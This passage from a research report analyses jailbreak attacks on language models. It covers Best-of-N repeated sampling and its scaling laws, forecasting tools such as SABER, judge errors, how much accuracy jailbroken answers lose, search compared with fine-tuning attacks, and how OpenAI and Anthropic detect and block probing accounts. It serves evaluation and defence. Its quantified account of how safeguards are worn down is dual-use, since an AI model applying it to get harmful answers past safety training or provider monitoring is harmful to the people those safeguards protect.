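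Stronger compression may be riskier. Kaya cites a 2026 audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed copies, including 2-bit and 3-bit ones. Developers who test only the original model can't know whether the copies people download behave the same way.

### Defenders can search too

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use the same kind of search to find its safest configuration. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried this with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The search could switch four safety instructions on or off and choose between three settings for a safety classifier, which gives 48 combinations. It looked for the lowest value of

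$$0.4A_m + 0.4A_j + 0.1B + 0.1L$$

where $A_m$ and $A_j$ are the success rates of malware requests and jailbreak prompts, $B$ is the share of harmless requests with answers that the classifier flagged, and $L$ is the response time. All four were on a common scale.

Abdulkadir first tested all 48 combinations on 150 prompts each. An automatic optimiser then found similarly good ones in about an eighth of the time, using 24 short trials of 30 prompts each and then full tests of the best five. Abdulkadir reports that the optimiser needed a tenth as many evaluations, which is correct if only the short trials are counted. With the full tests included, it used 1,470 prompts instead of 7,200, or about a fifth.

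The search was efficient, but there was little improvement to find. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 98% of the time with no protection and about 90% of the time with the best combinations of protections. Without the classifier, all four safety instructions together made no measurable difference. Malware requests succeeded 50% of the time with them and 48% without, a gap well within chance for 50 requests.

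The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the same classifier both blocked answers and scored the results. If it replaced every answer it flagged as harmful with a refusal, it should have flagged almost nothing afterwards. Either it flagged the refusals too, perhaps because it scored each answer together with the request, or it scored the answers before replacing them. The "strict" and "mild" settings are also named the wrong way round, since "strict" blocked only answers with a risk score of at least 0.8, while "mild" blocked everything from 0.5 up.

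A better test would use a separate judge and new prompts, for the same reasons as in the study by Shamsi and colleagues. A defender who tunes against one judge may end up with a configuration that only satisfies that judge. Defenders also have to choose one configuration for everyone, while attackers can use a different one for each request. A safety prompt only protects a product whose users can't change it, and someone with a developer account from the model's provider can write a different one.

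## Whether success keeps rising with more attempts

If each of an attacker's attempts at a single request has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.1\%$, this is about 63% after 1,000 attempts, 95% after 3,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. The chance that every attempt fails is multiplied by 0.999 with each further attempt, so it falls exponentially.

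Success over a set of requests rises more slowly, because $p$ differs between requests. For example, half the requests in a set might succeed on 1% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%.

| Attempts per request | Easier half | Harder half | Whole set | If every request had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

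By 1,000 attempts, the search has obtained answers to nearly all of the easier requests, so any further gain has to come from the harder ones. A tester who used only the average chance of success per attempt would predict 99% success at that point, but the actual rate is 55%.

### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) in their Best-of-N experiments roughly followed the formula

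$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The constant $b$ sets how quickly success grows, and $a$ sets the starting level. Many of the models had similar values of $b$, but $a$ varied a lot.

Failure on each single request should fall exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, found that it did, both in the Best-of-N data and in results from models that tried mathematics problems many times. The power law appeared only in the average failure rate, which fell more slowly because of a few very hard requests or problems.

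After $N$ attempts, the search has probably succeeded on every request with a $p$ well above $1/N$, so the unanswered ones are mostly those with a $p$ below that. If $f(p)$ describes how the requests are spread over the possible values of $p$, the expected share still unanswered is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if $f(p)$ behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero, the unanswered share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$ once $N$ is large. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies that $f(p)$ has this form near zero, where the hardest requests lie. The result matches the formula from Hughes and colleagues because $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost equal to the unanswered share when success is close to 100%.

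The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which success grew faster than any power law. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the search had succeeded on every request to this model within the budget, so no extremely hard requests slowed the average.

The power law therefore depends partly on the list of requests, and the same model could have a different $b$ on another list. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power law appears so often because people who build benchmarks choose items with a wide spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about tidy patterns.

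### A forecast from two published points

Two published results are enough to fit the formula. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. With natural logarithms, $-\log(0.41)$ is 0.892 and $-\log(0.78)$ is 0.248, so

$$b = \frac{\log(0.892/0.248)}{\log(10{,}000/100)} \approx 0.28 \qquad a = 0.892 \times 100^{b} \approx 3.2$$

The resulting curve predicts a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 75% at 6,000. Hughes and colleagues report 74% at 6,000. For GPT-4o, the same calculation starts from 49% at 100 attempts and 89% at 10,000. It predicts 75% at 1,000, which is what they observed.

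Both checks fall between the two points used to fit the curve, where almost any smooth curve would be accurate. Further out, the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches a 90% success rate at about 220,000 attempts and 95% at roughly 3 million, which is 300 times the largest number of attempts anyone made. Small errors in the data would also change the 95% forecast a lot. If the true success rate at 10,000 attempts were 80% instead of 78%, the forecast would fall to 1.3 million attempts, and if it were 76%, it would rise to 7 million.

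Hughes and colleagues tested a shorter extrapolation by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting success at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best. On GPT-4o, success also seemed to grow slightly faster than a power law. Hughes and colleagues suggest the search may eventually succeed on any request, but say this needs testing with many more attempts.

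### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer would like to know how a model holds up against 1,000 attempts per request without running all of them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that extending a straight line from a small test predicts this poorly. The points used to fit the line come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The slope of the curve may also change as the number of attempts grows.

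If the share of requests still unanswered after $N$ attempts is $0.9/N + 0.1/N^{0.1}$, it falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts that 0.5% will still be unanswered after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 5.1%, ten times as many. The prediction is too low because the first term, which is the larger one over the first ten attempts, shrinks much faster than the second, which makes up nearly all of the unanswered share by 1,000.

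Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how $p$ varies across the requests, then calculate the success rate from that. They also recommend using more of the test budget on the hardest requests, since the easy ones provide almost no information about a long search. This helped a lot on simulated data with a few very hard cases, but they had trouble isolating the benefit on their real datasets.

SABER, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Rochester, applies the same idea to jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues assume that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes. A fitting program then finds the beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. One of its two parameters, $\alpha$, describes how thinly the requests are spread near zero, and the forecast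 for $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 40% of requests are unanswered after 100 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the formula predicts that 20% will still be unanswered after 1,000, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it predicts 32%. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their formula.)

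SABER was compared with a naive forecast that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the naive forecast predicts that it will never succeed, although its true $p$ could easily be 1%. The table shows forecasts made from 100 attempts for the random text alterations used in Best-of-N.

| Model and judge | Naive forecast for 1,000 attempts | SABER forecast | Observed |
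|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, general model as judge | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general model as judge | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

Across all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average as 1.25, which doesn't match the 12 results. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, in the second row of the table.

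This is a clear improvement, but the average error slightly overstates SABER's accuracy. In six of the 12 combinations, the true success rate was above 97%, so a high forecast could not be far off. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe.

The method needs relatively little data. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For 95% success, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Those forecasts used 200 attempts per request, so they extrapolated little beyond the data. Feng and colleagues have released SABER as free software, so developers can easily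 use it on their own test results.

A SABER forecast applies only to the attack, model, judge and requests used to produce it, and it can fail even for those. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a variant of SABER on an attack that combined several techniques. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never, a pattern that a single beta distribution couldn't represent. The fitted curve didn't match the results even at 100 attempts, so the paper draws no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

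Requests that never succeed in testing make any forecast difficult. If a request fails in all 10,000 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its $p$ is below about 0.03%, but can't tell whether it is zero. If $p$ is zero, more attempts will never help, but if it is 0.02%, another 10,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

### How much the choice of curve matters

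SABER and the formula from Hughes and colleagues both assume that growth eventually settles into a power law. *Escaping Alignment* disputes this. In its tests on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the measured exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. The paper proposes that the difficulty of the requests, measured as $-\log p$, roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law implies, so in a long search the success rate rises faster than a power law would predict.

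The paper fitted this model to tests with up to 100 alterations per request and predicted the share of requests still unanswered at up to 10,000. Beyond the fitted range, its predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while predictions from a beta distribution were off by factors of 1.7 and almost 2. This is better evidence than SABER's tenfold extrapolation, but it comes from small open-weight models. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker can't do through a hosted interface. A test with ordinary character changes gave results with the same structure.

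Each of the three curves can be drawn through the two points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Bell curve in $-\log p$ | Power law in $-\log(\text{ASR})$ | Power law in the unanswered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 1,000 attempts | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Success after 6,000 attempts (observed: 74%) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Attempts needed for 90% | About 100,000 | About 220,000 | About 400,000 |
| Attempts needed for 95% | About 500,000 | About 3 million | About 10 million |

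The curves are almost identical within the data, but their estimates of the attempts needed for 95% success differ by a factor of about 20. At the 2024 rate of $1,352 per 10,000 attempts, reaching 95% would cost between $70,000 and $1.4 million. The actual cost of getting answers to the last few requests is unknown.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by how much computing they use. It describes success with a different curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off.

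### When growth turns exponential

A stronger attack can change the form of the curve as well as its level. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two regimes. Without an attack string in the prompt, or with a weak one, the unanswered share falls as a power law, which they call polynomial growth. With a strong attack string, it falls as

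$$C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}$$

where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. The exponential factor makes little difference at first and then takes over.

If some requests have a $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and growth stays polynomial. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, $\mu$ is positive and failure eventually falls exponentially. With a minimum of 0.1%, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 1,000 attempts and 0.00005 after 10,000, so almost every request would succeed by then.

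Halder and colleagues attacked versions of Llama and OLMo, an open model family, with strings produced by two optimisation methods. Success against Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from the power law, while success against a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. They conclude that the departure depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. If this holds for newer models, a developer could learn more from whether success follows the power law than from the success rate at any single number of attempts. But a comparison of one strong model and one weak one is little evidence for a general rule.

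*Escaping Alignment* offers a less alarming explanation for such a bend. Every finite list has a hardest request. Once the search has probably succeeded on all the others, the average failure rate depends mostly on that request and falls exponentially. The paper tested this on random subsets of its 400 requests. The curve bent later for larger subsets, as expected if the bend came from the length of the list rather than the model.

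The two explanations use the same arithmetic but differ on whether the minimum chance is a property of the model or of the list of requests. The subset test is convincing for random alterations, but it doesn't settle the question for the optimised strings that Halder and colleagues used, because *Escaping Alignment* didn't test those and excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step. Under either explanation, near-100% success on a benchmark may mean only that the search has run out of hard requests on that list, so it doesn't show that the model would answer every harmful request.

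The paper also implies that, for the same average difficulty, a wider spread of difficulty across requests makes a model easier to break in a short search but harder to break in a long one, because a few of the requests are so hard. A developer who evens out refusals across requests could therefore make the model safer against 10 attempts but less safe against 10,000.

### A theoretical limit on what the attacker misses

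Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, ask how close repeated sampling comes to the best possible attack. In their method, LIAR, a small language model writes $N$ short additions to a harmful request, and the attacker keeps the one that earns the highest reward. The reward measures how likely the target model is to give a particular harmful reply. Their theorem compares this with an ideal prompt writer that always maximises the reward:

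$$\text{gap in reward} \le \frac{\text{KL}}{N-1}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the ideal writer's choices differ from the small model's. It doesn't depend on $N$, so ten times as many samples would cut the maximum gap to about a tenth.

The bound can't be correct for the reward as the main text defines it. If one addition in 22,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the ideal writer always chooses that addition, which gives a KL of about 10. With 101 samples, the theorem would limit the gap to 0.1. But 101 random samples would include the right addition less than 0.5% of the time, so the real gap would be above 0.99. The theorem uses a different symbol for the gap than the definition does, so it presumably refers to a rescaled reward.

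Even a correct version would show only that more samples bring the attacker closer to the best that this type of prompt writer can achieve. It would not directly establish the attack success rate, because even the best might fail against a well-defended model. The experiments are more informative. LIAR succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with 100, averaged over six target models. The targets were mainly small open models from 2023, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, so these results are further evidence that repetition works on weak models.

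### What would break a forecast

All these forecasts assume that $p$ stays fixed for each request and that attempts are independent. The second assumption fails if an attacker resends the same altered prompt. Suppose half of all alterations never work and the other half work 10% of the time. Trying 20 different alterations would give a 64% chance of at least one success, but sending one randomly chosen alteration 20 times would give only a 44% chance, because half the time the attacker would have picked one that never works. *Escaping Alignment* found diminishing returns of this kind when it sampled many answers to each altered prompt.

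The judge's errors can look like progress. If the judge mistakes failures for successes at a constant rate, every request has a minimum chance of appearing to succeed, which is the condition for exponential growth. In *Escaping Alignment*, the curve for one Qwen model bent at about 100 attempts with a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, it had not bent after 10,000 attempts, and the paper's model predicted that it would at about 20,000.

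A provider that hosts the model can also end the search by blocking the attacker's account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account blocked, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, even with an unlimited budget for attempts.

The provider may also update the model during the search, which may make a forecast based on the old version worthless. OpenAI took only about a week to correct the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a downloaded copy faces neither problem, so long-range forecasts are more useful for open-weight models.

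Forecasts can also be too low, because real attackers learn from their failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict how risks grow as a model receives many more queries. It assumes the later queries resemble the tested ones, but warns that attackers may adjust their queries to the model's replies. Kazdan and colleagues likewise exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method. Leaving out adaptation could matter a lot, since rewriting requests in response to the model's replies worked far better than fixed disguises in Franco's tests on Claude Fable 5.

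## Whether fewer refusals mean equally useful harmful answers

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still gain nothing, because the answer can be vague, wrong or garbled. Success rates often don't show this. One attack translates requests into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported that it worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, but most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

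*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found a similar gap on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. One of the three models only translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 answers.

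### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, the test that produced the jailbreak-tuning scores. It combines a verdict on refusal ($r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise) with separate ratings, from 1 to 5, of how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is:

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

An answer with the lowest rating on both scales therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal.

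Suppose two attacks each get answers to 80 of 100 harmful requests. Both have an 80% success rate if any answer counts, but their scores can differ widely if the answers are graded on usefulness.

| | Requests answered | Specific | Convincing | Score per answer | Average over all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80 | 5 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| Attack B | 80 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

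Murphy and colleagues tuned GPT-4 on two different jailbreaks. The model refused similar shares of requests afterwards, 52% and 53%, but its average scores were 0.36 and 0.20. If refusals scored zero, the averages for answered requests were about 0.75 and 0.42. The second jailbreak made the model answer in a simple cipher, which probably made its answers worse.

To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers and took the median. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.58 for a search for refusal phrases. Most of the answers were harmless and easy to score, which lowered the judge's average error. On answers that people considered at least partly harmful, its error was 0.196. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the same weakness more generally. StrongREJECT did consistently well on two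 sets of answers, but ambiguous answers that weren't refusals remained much harder to classify.

Besides missing factual errors, the judge can miss that an answer no longer addresses the original request. In an example from Murphy and colleagues (February 2025), an automatic rewriting attack turned a request about obtaining a prescription drug by deception into a mild question about a fictional character. The judge still gave the answer a high harmfulness score.

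### Judge errors in a long search

False successes accumulate over repeated attempts just as real ones do. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The same judge would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate of a fine-tuned model that gets one attempt per request. An unchecked judge therefore favours search in any comparison of the two.

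Now suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts per request, the true success rate is 9.5%, but the judge flags an answer for 67% of requests. If people read the flagged answers, they find only one in eleven harmful and confirm a success on about 6% of requests. This is lower than the true rate because the program stops at the first flag, as it did in the Best-of-N tests. Resuming the search whenever a reader overrules the judge fixes this.

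*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labeled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. This makes the judges look worse than they would on all answers, but flagged answers are the ones a search collects. The study found that false flags inflated Best-of-N's success rate in particular, and it recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the share of flags that people confirm.

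Asking the judge several times is cheaper than hiring readers. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an answer as a success only if the judge calls it harmful every time. This works well against random errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, requiring three unanimous verdicts reduces the rate to one in a million. But repeated judging doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time, so the paper goes too far in claiming that every answer that passes is genuinely harmful.

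Human checking removes false successes of both kinds, but people who read only flagged answers can't find the harmful ones that the judge missed. They may also be unable to tell whether an answer's instructions would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model had complied, so a confident but nonsensical answer could count as harmful.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

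Researchers can measure correctness more reliably with harmless questions that have known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions about mathematics and biology, got past the refusals with eight kinds of attack, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is the accuracy of the answers obtained with the jailbreak. Refusals don't count towards $A_J$, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers.

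The largest loss came from PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. Under PAIR, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly in both mathematics and biology. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying also had little effect on accuracy, although that attack got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate how much accuracy the model would lose.

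The fine-tuning result may be too favourable, because the team trained the models on questions with correct answers from the same subjects. This could have improved the models' accuracy as well as removing the refusals. A criminal is unlikely to have a large set of correct answers about weapons. Murphy and colleagues' general-knowledge test is somewhat reassuring, because they trained on harmful examples and most of the models kept their scores.

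The 2026 evidence covers only prompts. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best.

| Model | Average accuracy without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
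|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 84% | 76% | 8% |

More than half of the loss on Opus 4.6 came from the set of questions about cloning DNA, where accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four sets, the model lost an average of 3.5%. The model lost only 2% under the attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

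These percentages understate the damage to weaker models, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. On a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 39%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Nikolić and colleagues had found that jailbreaks reduced answer quality no less in larger models, at least among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks probably explains some of the difference between the two studies' results. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study, 19 used codes or ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. But an attack that changes the question can make the answer worse however capable the model is.

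Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training open-ended biology tasks that involved searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks cut its scores by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. The team had to adapt the jailbreaks to this setting, and a better adaptation might reduce scores less.

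Neither study included Best-of-N. Its scrambled letters and stray capitals probably do little harm to a strong model's answers, since the stronger Claude models lost almost nothing when Zhu and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking numbers. If so, fine-tuning would have only a small advantage in quality over a simple search on the best models. Fine-tuning's advantage over elaborate prompts on weaker models is much better supported.

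### Search and fine-tuning side by side

The table treats Best-of-N as the typical search and jailbreak-tuning through a provider's service as the typical fine-tuning attack, except where it states otherwise.

| | Configuration search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account or a downloaded model (measured) | A training service or the weights (measured) |
| Starting cost | Almost nothing beyond a short program (inferred) | About $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per hosted training job (measured) |
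| Cost of each further request | At most $9 for 100 attempts on GPT-4o in 2024, with about half of requests answered (measured) | About the price of one answer (inferred) |
| Persistence | A successful prompt worked again 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model (measured) | Lasts until the attacker loses the tuned model (inferred) |
| Breadth of requests | One at a time; combined techniques covered whole domains on two of four leading models in July 2026 (measured) | Most requests in six categories of harm (measured) |
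| Answer quality | Other prompt attacks cost from almost none of the model's accuracy to 91% of it (measured) | Little loss on Llama 3.1 and on three of four OpenAI models (measured) |
| Visibility to the provider | Many refused requests, often from one account (inferred) | The provider receives the training data, and Amazon's screening blocked some jobs (measured) |

The measurements come from different models, requests and judges, so they can't be combined into an overall conclusion. When the model has been downloaded, the provider doesn't see either the prompt and settings search or the fine-tuning.

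### The experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would run both the search and the fine-tuning on the same model, with equal budgets. Each budget would have to cover all attempts, including failed training jobs and rejected prompts, and any judge that guided the search. Researchers would test both attacks on requests that had not been used to develop prompts or to train the model. A separate judge would score all the final answers, and people would check them without knowing which attack produced them. The result would be the number of useful answers per dollar.

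Some of the requests should have answers that can be marked right or wrong, as in Nikolić and colleagues' method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends sending the unchanged requests as many times as the attack sends altered ones, to separate the attack's effect from the effect of repetition.

Which method is better for the attacker probably depends on how many answers they want. If training costs $F$ and each useful answer costs $d$ more by search than from the tuned model, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after $F/d$ answers. Suppose training costs $50 and search costs match the GPT-4o figures, ignoring the small cost of using the tuned model. Fine-tuning then becomes cheaper after three answers if the published $9 covers one request, but only after about 430 if it covers all 159. We therefore can't answer even this simple version of the question from the published numbers. The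 experiment should compare the two methods at several budgets and with both short and long lists of requests.

No one appears to have published this experiment, though several teams have run parts of it. Nikolić and colleagues tested prompts and fine-tuning on the same models and questions, but didn't equalise spending. Beyer and colleagues gave attacks equal computing and found that sampling more answers could raise success by up to 37 percentage points, but they compared only prompt attacks. Struppek and colleagues gave prefill and edited weights five attempts each on the same requests, but they edited the weights to suppress refusals, which isn't the same as fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues used the same requests and judge for both methods, but ran Best-of-N only once per request and left repeated runs of both methods to future work.

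## Whether a search can be detected

A company that hosts a model receives every request and knows which account sent it, so a search leaves a record. Best-of-N sends hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one harmful request, and a well-defended model refuses nearly all of them. Someone searching over configurations also changes the settings in a regular pattern, such as sending the same request under a dozen system prompts at five temperatures each. That pattern is harder to see when a model doesn't accept custom sampling settings, but the company can still see the near-copies and the refusals.

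A search is easiest to detect while it is under way, because the attacker's failed attempts produce refusals. An attacker who already has a universal jailbreak or a fine-tuned model gets few refusals, so the provider has to rely on other checks, such as safety classifiers.

### One request or a whole history

A search is easier to detect by counting flags across a customer's requests than by judging each request alone. Suppose a check flags 30% of the requests in a search and 0.1% of ordinary requests. It misses 70% of the attacker's requests, and the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 requests, however, the attacker would average 30 flags and an ordinary customer 0.1. A rule that acts on five flags would catch the attacker almost every time. If flags were independent, it would wrongly catch about one in 14 million ordinary customers who each sent 100 requests.

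The main weakness of this method is that false alarms aren't independent. Someone who studies computer viruses for a living may set off the check every day, so the real rate of false alarms is much higher than the calculated rate.

An account's history also helps less when each attempt is more likely to succeed, so monitoring accounts adds most to models that already refuse reliably. If the provider acts after 50 attempts, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt will probably have an answer already. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of having one by then.

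### How OpenAI warns and blocks customers

OpenAI introduced account checks with GPT-5. The checks sort requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

Many of these organisations run products with thousands of users. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that they attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for each user, such as a scrambled version of their email address. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole organisation, but it relies on the organisation to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

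A mistaken block of this kind could be harmful, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. It uses these blocks only when it is highly confident of a violation, and it may first delay a user's answers while it runs more checks.

As of late November 2026, the guide still described these rules in terms of GPT-5, although its sample code used GPT-6.1 Terra, so it is unclear whether the seven-day period applies to every newer model. The checks focus on biological and chemical activity, and OpenAI says the criteria may change.

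OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out separate rules for hacking, under which suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. If an organisation uses identifiers, OpenAI can suspend a single user after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, the entire organisation can lose access. Customers can appeal to get access back "before the 7-day period ends", so the seven days seem to be the length of the suspension, not a notice period before it.

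Milder measures also depend on an account's recent activity. In a June 2026 help page, OpenAI says a high volume of risky requests can trigger extra checks on everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests on unrelated subjects. The checks end once recent activity no longer meets the criteria, and a notice about them doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation.

### How long providers keep the record

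A provider can study a customer's history only if someone stores it. Some businesses have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Until recently, OpenAI's safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts as risks that may become visible only across several interactions.

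Anthropic adopted a stricter rule in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the same rule, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says its own interface returns an error if a request comes from an organisation or workspace without 30-day retention. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's other models.

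Many businesses objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models under these terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

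The headline on Willing's article overstates the policy. Thirty-day retention is still the default for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic named only the Fable models in its temporary exception.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default storage | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Zero retention | For approved customers | For eligible customers of the Fable models, temporarily |
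| Monitoring of data the customer holds | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026 |
| Who receives an alert | The customer, with full details; OpenAI, with only the type and severity | The customer |

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved much closer together on data retention since August, when Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented them as opposites. OpenAI also keeps monitoring logs by default, and it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models.

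The last row of the table could still matter. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags straight to the customer. This works well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but less well if the customer is the attacker. Even then, Anthropic's classifiers and other enforcement systems continue to run on all traffic.

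### Detection before language models

The idea of looking for near-copies comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can change a few pixels, see how the output changes, and repeat this many times. Each query is almost identical to the one before it.

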